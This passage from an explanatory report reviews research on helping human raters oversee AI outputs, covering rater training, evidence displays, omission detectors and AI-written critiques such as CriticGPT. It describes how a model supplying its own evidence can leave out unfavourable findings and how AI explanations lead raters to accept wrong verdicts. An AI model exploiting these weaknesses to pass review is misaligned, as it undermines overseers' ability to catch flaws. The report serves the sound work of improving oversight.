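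Raters can also work in sequence, with one reviewing another's marks. In Riley and colleagues' experiment, a new rater changed more than the original rater did on a second look. Raters added new marks equal to 55% to 59% of the original number when they reviewed another person's marks, compared with 30% to 41% when they reviewed their own. They also removed 21% to 25% of the other person's marks.

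A second rater may trust the first too much. To test this, Riley and colleagues added false marks to passages where none of the earlier raters had found an error. On average, raters left 13% of the false marks unchanged in the Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in the English-to-German ones. Most raters left a smaller share than these averages, but one left 79%. An organisation could use false marks in the same way to find raters who approve whatever they receive.

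Like a second rater, a second output could sometimes help. Popov and colleagues found that the raters without formal translation training caught 39.3% of the errors when they compared translations of the same text, up from 31.8% when they saw one translation at a time. The share of their marks that matched nothing in the reference barely changed. Comparison could be especially useful for finding omissions, because a liver warning in one summary draws attention to its absence from another. However, comparison cannot reveal a fact that both summaries leave out.

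### Training

Short training sessions often have small effects. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowd workers whether people or GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had written a set of stories, news articles and recipes. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

The researchers tried three kinds of training, each with 390 new workers. One group read instructions about which features of a text were useful clues and which were misleading, and scored 52%. A second group practised on three example texts, with the answer and an explanation after each, and scored 55%. The third group practised on pairs of human and machine texts, and scored 53%. Only the second group's gain was statistically significant, and it was not significant when stories, news and recipes were analysed separately.

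Examples did change what the workers paid attention to. In samples of their comments, the share of remarks about content rose from 25% to 50%, while remarks about style and grammar became less common. The workers also became more confident, choosing "definitely" for about 65% of their answers, up from 50%, although their accuracy rose by only five points. Training that raises raters' confidence more than their accuracy could lead them, and the people who use their ratings, to trust bad judgements.

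Longer practice with feedback seems to work better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 254 Czech speakers into two groups and showed them 20 pairs of texts, each with one human text and one by GPT-4o. One group learned the right answer after every pair, and the other only at the end. The group with immediate feedback improved during the experiment and was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the other group.

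Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without it, people made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and their most confident answers were worse than guessing. The confident answers of people who received feedback were usually right. Average confidence was about the same in both groups, so the feedback mainly helped people learn when to be confident.

Both experiments tested whether raters could tell who wrote a text, not whether they could find flaws in it. Raters can learn a particular model's style from the text alone, but style doesn't reveal that a summary has left out a liver warning. Feedback might still help raters detect omissions if it taught them to read the source first or to look for warnings and unfavourable results. Outputs with planted flaws would be good training material, though the organisation would need different outputs to test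 whether the training worked.

Practice may explain some gains that look like the effect of training. The hurried readers in the reading test improved from 39.5% to 58.4% correct over several rounds, probably because they found better ways to search. Raters in a fact-checking study went from 75.1% to 82.7% between waves. To test its training, an organisation therefore needs an untrained group that does the same amount of rating.

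Translation raters often get a list of error categories as well as training. One widely used list, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, has 36 subcategories in its core version and about 200 in its full version. Popov and colleagues argued that so many choices overload raters, and replaced them with ten main categories, including omission. A category for omissions at least reminds raters to look for them, but the researchers' experiment did not test whether raters found more omissions as a result.

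Choosing better raters may matter more than the list of error categories. In the comparison of English-to-Russian translations, raters whose English had been tested marked five times as many errors as the competition raters, although both groups used nearly the same procedure without detailed categories. The tested raters also had examples of major and minor errors in their instructions and took much longer.

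*Towards Fine-Grained Information* combined training with selection. Annotators were trained and then took a 100-example exam, and the researchers hired only those who scored at least 95%. When another professional repeated a tenth of the work, the two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97 out of 1. The exam may explain much of this agreement, because it excluded people who would have disagreed. Agreement also provides little information about omissions that both annotators missed.

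The best-known trial of training with planted flaws involved peer reviewers and human-written papers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers about clinical trials. They sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, one at a time over several months. After the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, another received a self-study package and a control group got neither.

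*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) before the training. On the second paper, the self-study group found 3.14 and the full-day group found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the control group. Both gains were statistically significant, but even the trained reviewers missed about two thirds of the errors. The full day took far more of the reviewers' time than the self-study package and worked no better, although 81% of those who attended and gave an opinion had expected their reviews to improve.

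The trial did not measure false alarms, since every paper had the same number of planted errors and deserved rejection. Trained reviewers may have become harsher rather than better at finding errors. On the second paper, 92% of the self-study group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. For raters judging whole outputs, a similar increase in detection, from 24% to 35%, would leave d′ unchanged if false alarms rose from 10% to 17%.

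The planted errors were problems with the trials' methods, and the averages do not show how many were omissions. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Schroter and colleagues singled out errors about a study's context as especially easy to miss. Training that covers only the usual problems with methods may therefore do little to help raters notice a missing caveat about which patients a result applies to.

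The benefit also shrank with time. About six months later, the trained groups found 3.37 and 3.18 errors in the third paper, while the control group found 2.71. Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent, because the difference was not significant after they adjusted for the reviewers' earlier scores and the number of comparisons.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, appears to include the same results. It estimates that trained reviewers found 0.55 more errors out of nine (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90) and rates this evidence as low-certainty. So the training may have had a small lasting effect, but an organisation would probably have to repeat it to keep the larger initial gain.

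## Showing raters the evidence

A rater who knows to check the source still has to find the right passage in it. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), this search was the slowest part of checking summaries. Raters who can't find the passage may also mark correct text as wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, and many workers marked too much text as wrong. The researchers suspected that this happened when workers could not quickly find the supporting information in a long source.

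An AI tool can search for evidence, but its designers must decide how much of its work to show. Suppose a rater is checking output A's claim that 60% of the patients in one drug trial improved. The tool could show search results (links with short excerpts), a quotation that gives the figure as 40%, or the whole review with that sentence highlighted. It could also show its reasoning, its verdict that the claim is wrong, and its confidence in that verdict. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about Google DeepMind's work on such tools, Bridgers (2024) noted that some displays may be more helpful than others but also more leading.

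### Explanations and retrieved passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to try to fool readers, and half the claims were false. Some workers saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search program, an explanation with a verdict from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), or both.

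Workers who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Accuracy was 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation, but workers took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and only 1.0 minute with the explanation. However, these averages don't show how accurate workers were when ChatGPT was wrong.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
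|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, workers did worse than those with no help. Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy, and it raised the time to 2.7 minutes.

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, so the workers who read its explanations would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict. Even if the AI were right 95% of the time, workers who responded as they do in the table would be right only about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. To be more accurate than an AI that is usually right, people have to catch its mistakes, and the explanations made them worse at that.

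Workers who overruled a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false while listing facts that supported it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give raters fewer signs that an explanation is wrong.

### Ten conditions at Google DeepMind

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested more displays on a chatbot's real outputs in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They collected 1,918 sentences from responses that Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

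The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence for and against each one, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. A program checks that the quotations match the search results word for word. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

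In the first wave, 475 people rated sentences without AI help. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%), while the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Using the raters' vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the 89.3% may be slightly too high.

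The second wave tested whether AI help could improve ratings of the sentences that were hard for the AI. One group of raters had no help, and nine others each saw a different display. Each group had about 72 people. One display had only search results, and another added selected quotations. Six showed different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, and the last showed a debate, with reports supporting opposite verdicts. The displays included a warning that the information could be misleading.

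Only search results with quotations, which the researchers call the evidence display, led to significantly higher accuracy than no help. Accuracy on the 280 sentences was 73.3% with this display. The paper gives the accuracy without help as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in another, and the second figure fits the more detailed results below.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
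|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Showing reasoning and verdicts together helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score, but no evidence or reasoning, also caused over-reliance. When raters saw only the verdict, the drop on sentences the AI got wrong was not statistically significant.

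The evidence display helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that an AI can find useful quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Selecting the quotations seems to matter, because raters who saw only search results did no better than those without help. All the displays slowed raters, and search results alone slowed them most.

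The overall gain from evidence could still be partly luck. If evidence had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. With nine displays, the chance of at least one such difference is about 19%, if the comparisons are treated as independent. Si and colleagues found similar results, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But accuracy combines detection and false alarms, so we can't tell from it whether raters found more false sentences or wrongly flagged fewer true ones.

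### Practice and pay

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the evidence display, this time from a pool that included people from the earlier waves. On the 280 hard sentences, the majority vote of these raters was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using the unaided raters from the first wave.

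Evidence may explain only part of the improvement because, as the researchers acknowledge, many of the raters could have become more skilled since the first wave. In the next wave, unaided raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, which suggests that practice mattered. On the hard sentences, their individual accuracy was 74.1%, and showing raters evidence did not significantly improve it. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

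When the researchers again combined raters' majority votes with the AI's verdicts, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. This wave had fewer ratings per sentence, which could explain some of the difference from 91.3%. But if practised raters do almost as well without seeing the evidence, an organisation may need to show it only to newcomers.

Paying raters for accuracy had a more limited effect. In a separate test, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them. Among raters who could earn the bonus, those shown evidence were not significantly more accurate than those without help (72.4% compared with 68.9%).

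All of these waves tested explicit errors. The raters could see the full response, but they judged one sentence at a time, so the study could not measure whether they noticed missing caveats. For example, every sentence in output B is true, so a rater could mark each one "accurate" without learning about the liver warning.

### Highlighted passages and errors

Highlighting leaves evidence in place, so raters can read the text around it. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on summaries of science fiction stories averaging about 5,200 words. Raters checked 50 short statements with planted errors, such as a wrong name or an added "not", and 50 correct ones. Some raters saw no highlights, some saw up to five source passages selected by a program, and some saw passages that the researchers had picked by hand.

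Raters were 93% accurate without highlights and 92% accurate with either the program's highlights or hand-picked ones. The median time per statement was 41 seconds without highlights, 48 with the program's and 40 with the hand-picked ones. Highlights saved more time on the first five statements, which took raters 116 seconds each without highlights, 85 with the program's and 60 with the hand-picked ones. This advantage faded as raters got to know the story, so highlighting may be more useful when they check only a few claims per source.

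The passages were also least useful when the summary was wrong. If the source contains no support for a claim, a program can only highlight something loosely related, and the rater still has to search the rest. Most of the raters Krishna and colleagues surveyed said they needed to read the whole source. However, the experiment did not test omissions, and accuracy was already at 93%, which left little room for highlights to improve it.

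Translation studies have tested using an AI to highlight possible errors in the output itself. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave professional translators English-to-German translations in which a GPT-4 tool had already marked errors. The translators could remove, change or add marks before scoring each translation. They took 52 seconds per passage, compared with 58 for people who started without marks. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, largely because the AI supplied so many of the marks.

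Such marks could lead raters to ignore everything the AI leaves unmarked. Zouhar and colleagues tested this by planting errors that the AI had not marked. Translators who saw the AI's marks found 71% of the planted errors, compared with 56% for translators who didn't. That is reassuring, but at least some of the planted errors were nonsense, such as "squirrels are never" in a sentence about postponing a meeting. Someone who trusts the marks could more easily miss a subtle mistake. The marks also made translators' scores more consistent, but people who see the same marks could agree more even if the marks are wrong.

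*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlighting possible errors helps professional translators correct translations from English into Italian and Dutch. The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed meanings and wrong numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without, but highlights did not consistently save time. Yet most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, so an organisation should measure the effect of highlights instead of relying on raters' opinions.

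The effect of highlights on the amount of editing also varied by language. Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much text with highlights, while translators into Dutch edited about a third less. Each language had only three translators per display, so the difference may come from the individuals. It is still a reason to measure false alarms, because some raters may respond to highlights by editing more throughout the text.

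Highlights were less useful to people who could not read the output. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share. Participants first decided without help and then saw one of four aids. The table shows their accuracy with each aid and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

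| Aid | Accuracy with the aid | Right answers changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish text | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| AI's explanation of the translation's quality | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

Highlighting was the only aid that did not significantly improve accuracy. In the most successful aid, an AI wrote questions about the English original and answered them twice, once from the original and once from the translation after turning it back into English. Participants could then compare the answers. Because the questions came from the original, they could also expose missing information, although Ki and colleagues did not measure omissions separately.

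### Who chooses the evidence

Output C reports the two favourable trials and leaves out the other three. Suppose the model that wrote it also provides the evidence, showing a quotation from each favourable trial beside the claim that the drug worked. Both quotations are accurate and support the claim, so the rater approves the summary. The quotations make the claim easier to check, but they leave out the same three trials as the summary.

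This can happen without any intent to mislead. A tool that finds the passages behind a summary will return the two favourable trials, because the summary came from them. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes a display that links phrases in a summary to matching passages in patients' medical records. The display helped readers answer questions about the records significantly faster. But every link starts from something in the summary, so no link would lead directly to an omitted liver warning.

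A separate tool can look for evidence that the model left out. Jain and colleagues trained their fact-checker to search for evidence both for and against a claim. The tool's query also matters, because searching for "trials in which the drug worked" is likely to reproduce the bias, while searching for "all trials of the drug" gives the rater a chance to see the other three.

Even a separate tool can be biased towards the model's outputs. Zouhar and colleagues found that their GPT-4 tool and the people who used its marks both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. They warn that this probably reflects a bias towards systems built on the same model, and suggest using a different model to mark errors.

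Gaps in the evidence can also harm raters' judgement. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten retrieved paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims. Workers who saw only those paragraphs were much less accurate on these claims, though the claims may also have been harder. These gaps were accidental. One-sided evidence could mislead raters more, because all the missing evidence points the same way.

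Choosing some of the evidence at random offers partial protection. If two of the five trials are favourable and a display picks two at random, the chance that both are favourable is 2/5 × 1/4, or 10%, so the rater would see at least one unfavourable trial 90% of the time. But random selection is a poor way to find a single missing caveat. Ten random sentences from a 580-sentence hospital record would include any particular sentence less than 2% of the time.

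### Marking what the output did not use

A reverse display starts from the source and marks passages that the output did not use. It would mark the liver warning for output B and the three missing trials for output C. The rater then only has to decide whether each marked passage belongs in the summary.

A display that marked everything a summary left out would mark most of the source. Lin and colleagues designed their omission detector to avoid this. It keeps a set number of source sentences, those most likely to belong in the summary, and shows the ones the summary does not cover. Keeping more sentences can reveal more omissions but gives raters more to read.

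This could save raters a lot of time. Ten sentences of 15 words take less than a minute to read, while the full record takes about 36 minutes. Clinicians confirmed many of the detector's suggestions, but this does not show how many omissions it missed or whether raters would catch more with the detector's help than by reading the source themselves.

Such a detector can miss an omission by ranking an unusual but important warning too low to show, or by counting a vague phrase such as "regular blood tests" as covering the liver warning. Either way, the warning stays unmarked, and a rater who trusts the display may not look for it.

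Dimming less important text instead of hiding it reduces this risk. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) describes a display that keeps the whole source on the screen and shows the words an AI rates as less important in lighter but readable text. According to *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024), people who used this display answered questions about a text faster and more accurately than people who read the text in ordinary type. An earlier version let readers hide the less important words, but readers then could not notice when the AI had hidden something they needed.

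Those user studies measured how well people understood a source, but raters must also compare the source with an output. A display for raters could dim the passages that a summary covers and leave the rest at normal contrast. The liver warning would then stand out, and if the AI wrongly dimmed it, the rater could still read it.

For large collections, a map may be more practical. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) gives an example with 60 news articles, half about business and half about science. The display arranges the articles by meaning and shows where the summary falls among them, so a user can see that the summary covers only part of the collection. This could reveal a neglected topic, but the five drug trials might all appear close together because they concern the same drug. The map would expose the selection in output C only if it also showed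 which trials were favourable.

An organisation that tests a reverse display with planted omissions should include some that the tool fails to mark. If raters with the display find fewer of these than raters who spend the same time with the plain source, the marks are drawing attention away from the unmarked text.

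## Giving raters AI-written critiques

Marking an unused passage shows a rater where to look, but the rater still has to work out what is wrong. A critique states the flaw. For output A, it might read "The review puts the share of patients who improved at 40%, not 60%", and for output B, "The answer should mention that the drug can damage the liver". The rater can check either claim against the review in a minute or two, even if they would never have thought to look for it.

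Researchers call a model that writes such comments a critic. Much of the evidence comes from two OpenAI projects. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested critiques of summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a critic for computer code.

### How developers train a critic

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate about 15,000 critiques written by contractors. The contractors wrote questions that asked for a summary of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They then criticised a model's answers, naming one specific problem in each critique. They labelled each problem by severity and by type, such as coverage (the answer lacks relevant information) or accuracy.

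Contractors also made about 42,000 judgements of whether a model-written critique was helpful, and the model learned to predict those too. Its helpfulness score for a critique is the probability it assigns to "yes". The model critiqued summaries it had written itself.

OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, which is based on GPT-4. Contractors first inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They could run an existing critic on the edited code and were told to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

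The contractors then compared four critiques of the edited code, three by models and one made from their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, missed any other serious problem, or contained a nitpick or an invented problem. They also ranked the critiques overall, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings.

Contractors can judge a critique against the inserted bug. They agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse in automated tests.

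Saunders and colleagues showed raters up to eight short critiques of a summary, sorted by helpfulness score. Raters could click to copy a critique into their own list and edit it. Raters using CriticGPT opened a review that already contained its comments, each attached to a quotation from the code. They could keep, change or delete these comments and add their own.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested their critic on texts of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. For each question, the model wrote one answer and a contractor wrote two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Two raters judged each answer, one with critiques and one without, so each question had six raters. They had no time limit and were told to list as many flaws as they could but to read only as much of the text as they needed.

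Raters who saw AI-written critiques listed about 50% more flaws than unaided raters. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's answers, compared with 54% for unaided raters, and rated the answers 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6. Most of the flaws they listed came from the suggested critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

Listing more flaws with AI-written suggestions took little extra time. In an earlier trial, raters listed 0.74 flaws per answer in 6.3 minutes without help. With four suggestions, they listed 1.06 flaws in 5.8 minutes, and with eight they listed 1.31 in 6.3 minutes.

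A longer list of flaws is no improvement if raters are accepting bad critiques. The misleading answers helped check for this, because the contractors who wrote them recorded the flaw they intended, usually one per answer. The contractors could then judge whether raters had found that flaw and whether the other critiques were valid.

| Misleading answers | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
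| Raters found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of raters' critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The gain of 18 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 32 points. The share of valid critiques barely changed, which suggests that raters did not accept suggestions indiscriminately. But because raters listed more critiques, the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per answer.

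All of these answers had a flaw, and Saunders and colleagues did not report the same check for the honest answers. We therefore don't know how often critiques led raters to flag a sound summary, so we can't calculate d′.

Most of the model's critiques were about missing information, and raters who saw critiques listed many more omissions but only modestly more inaccuracies. A separate breakdown by severity shows that the largest increase was in minor flaws, although raters also listed more major and critical ones. The paper does not combine the two breakdowns, so it is unclear how many of the additional omissions mattered, though some probably did not. In one published example, the model wrote eight critiques of a summary of a woman's family, and six were about the missing names or sexes of her children.

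It is also unclear how much critiques helped raters find the intended omissions, because the figures of 27% and 45% combine all types of flaw. Contractors were told to vary the flaws they introduced, sometimes contradicting the text and sometimes leaving out important details, and they labelled each flaw by type.

The paper's appendix includes ten randomly chosen examples in which raters used at least one suggestion for every answer. Five of the ten intended flaws are labelled coverage problems. Of the five answers with those flaws, two say only "No answer" and a third says only "Earthquakes can't be predicted." Only the other two look complete, as output B does.

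In one of those two cases, the contractor had removed a sentence about a woman who lost her status as a convert to Judaism because she wore trousers and left her hair uncovered. The unaided rater vaguely mentioned hair, while the aided rater used a suggestion that named both details. In the other case, the contractor had removed a sentence saying that a government department had almost 50 responsibilities. Both raters missed this and complained about irrelevant details instead. Two cases are too few to support a conclusion, but they show why the 45% figure might not apply to omissions like the missing liver warning.

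Finding more flaws does not guarantee better training data. Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help raters choose the better of two answers, as RLHF requires. They treated the combined judgement of five unaided raters as correct. Human-written critiques significantly improved a single rater's accuracy, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance.

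OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary of the project, reports that the critic was better at predicting whether an answer was flawed than at writing a critique that identified the flaw. Larger models did not narrow this gap. Because the critic could detect some flaws that it failed to explain, a list of only trivial critiques is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

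### Critiques of code

McAleese and colleagues drew their code reviewers from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These contractors typically had five years of Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code, but CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular code libraries, for example) and to the difficulty of the bugs.

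Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time for code with inserted bugs and 63% of the time for code with natural bugs. The natural bugs were ChatGPT mistakes that an earlier rater had noticed, so they were easier to find and usually less serious than the inserted ones.

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than those who worked alone, meaning that they left out fewer serious problems. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but included fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. Contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. They apparently helped mainly by removing bad comments rather than by finding problems CriticGPT had missed.

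McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". Most of the answers were for tasks that did not involve code. Whenever the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

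The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If the critic flagged half of all answers, the contractors would have found serious problems in 12% of the full set, twice the rate of the second raters. If it flagged a quarter, the contractors would have found serious problems in 6%, the same rate as the second raters, but would have reviewed only a quarter as many answers. McAleese and colleagues do not report what share of answers the critic flagged. Reading a critique could also have made the contractors harsher.

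Most of the evidence on CriticGPT concerns the quality of critiques, but one experiment measured whether raters reached the right verdict. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly help. The problems were so hard that the researchers had to generate many solutions to get a correct one, and they suspect that a single critique by an early version of the critic was not enough to catch the remaining bugs.

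### Where a comment about an omission can go

CriticGPT has to attach each comment to a quotation from the answer. This format suits explicit errors. For output A, CriticGPT could quote "60% of patients improved" and add that the review gives 40%. Output B has no sentence about the liver to quote, so a critic that starts by choosing a passage has no obvious place to mention the missing warning. The critic built by Saunders and colleagues had no such restriction and often began its critiques with "The answer should mention".

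This difference could make CriticGPT's format worse for finding omissions, but that is an inference from the two designs. Neither team compared the formats, and the projects also differed in their tasks, models and training methods.

Under the quotation rule, a critic can still point out an omission by attaching a comment to something nearby. In one example, CriticGPT quoted a line that encodes a message and commented that the program did not handle a failure at that step. It could similarly attach a comment about the missing liver warning to the sentence "the drug worked". However, it would have to connect that sentence with a warning elsewhere in the review, and a rater might think the comment was about the quoted words.

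A better rule would let critics quote the source. Saunders and colleagues used such a rule for some of their human-written critiques, requiring contractors to highlight the relevant passage in the source for a coverage problem and the words in the answer for an accuracy problem. A critic following this rule would quote the liver warning from the review, and the rater could read it in context.

Source quotations may save time too. When Saunders and colleagues added quotations to their critic's suggestions, with buttons that took raters to the quoted passages, raters finished a little under a minute sooner and listed the same number of flaws. A simple program that highlighted the longest runs of words shared by the critique and the source saved almost as much time.

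Selective evidence fits neither format well. A complete critique of output C would need three quotations and a comment explaining that all three missing trials were unfavourable. If a critic wrote one short comment per missing trial, the rater could see only three minor gaps. McAleese and colleagues mention a similar limitation for code, where a complex bug can be spread over many lines, and say they have not investigated such cases. Neither project measured selective evidence.

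The choice of training flaws probably matters as much as the format. McAleese and colleagues found that one version of CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. If contractors plant only false statements, a critic could likewise learn to ignore omissions. Developers who want critiques to point out omissions should therefore have contractors delete caveats and unfavourable findings as well as change facts. Fox and colleagues planted omissions and found that AI checkers already have difficulty detecting them.

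### Nitpicks and invented flaws

In another of McAleese and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT had to write a program that opens files only from a folder called "safedir". The program checked whether a file's location began with that name. CriticGPT correctly flagged that a folder with a similar name, such as "safedir2", would also pass the check. But it also flagged that the program could read files but not write to them, and that its error messages could reveal sensitive information. The researchers acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these other issues. In a different example, at least one of its comments described a bug that did not exist.

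Critiques that list more possible flaws are more likely to include the real one, but they are also more likely to include nitpicks and invented flaws. CriticGPT produced nitpicks and invented flaws less often than ChatGPT but more often than people.

McAleese and colleagues built in a way to adjust this trade-off. Their system generates 28 versions of a critique and keeps the one with the highest total:

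total = reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 2.0 to a critique with two quotations and 1.7 to one with five. With no length bonus, the system keeps the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.2 per quotation, the totals are 2.4 and 2.7, so it keeps the longer one. An organisation can change the bonus without retraining the critic.

The researchers could not determine the best setting for producing training data because it was too expensive to train a separate model on the ratings collected at each setting.

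OpenAI later favoured fewer false alarms when it built a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers will stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They estimate the value of showing a comment as:

value = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose a comment takes five minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another ten. If catching a serious bug saves an hour, a comment about one is worth showing when it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If catching a small problem saves only six minutes, the comment needs more than about a 94% chance. By this reasoning, a critic for raters should mention a possible missing liver warning even when the comment is probably wrong, but mention a missing date only when it is almost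 certainly right.

The newer reviewer can search all of a project's files and run code, while CriticGPT was given only a question and an answer. Trębacz and colleagues found that this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. For summaries, the equivalent would be to give the critic the complete source and let it search for related evidence.

Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a revision. These figures don't measure how many bugs both the reviewer and the programmers missed, and some revisions could have been unnecessary. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer changes needed later bug fixes, which is more direct evidence of a benefit, but they give no figure.

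Reactions elsewhere have been more mixed. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) asked expert programmers to comment on AI reviews of ten pieces of the company's code. Their complaints included wrong details, irrelevant or completely incorrect comments, and excessive length, although the prompt had asked for fewer than 50 words.

A critic's instructions can also greatly affect what it finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two reviewing models detected only a small fraction of 145 planted errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify what they read roughly doubled the number they found. The experiment did not test whether the reviews helped people, but an organisation can easily try several prompts on outputs with planted flaws before showing the critiques to raters.

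### Raters who stop at the list

A list of flaws can lead raters to neglect everything that is not on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error people make with automated aids: following incorrect advice and missing problems the aid did not flag. Critiques can cause the second kind even when every comment is correct.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested AI-written reviews with 29 developers and 12 small programs. The researchers planted 48 problems, including bugs, duplicated code and comments that did not match the code. Some developers reviewed a program from scratch. Others started with either a review by GPT-4 or a list of all the planted problems, which the researchers presented as AI-written.

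| Review supplied | Planted problems found (median) | Problems reported (mean) | Time taken (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 7.7 | 37 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 | 42 minutes |
| Complete list | 100% | 9.6 | 50 minutes |

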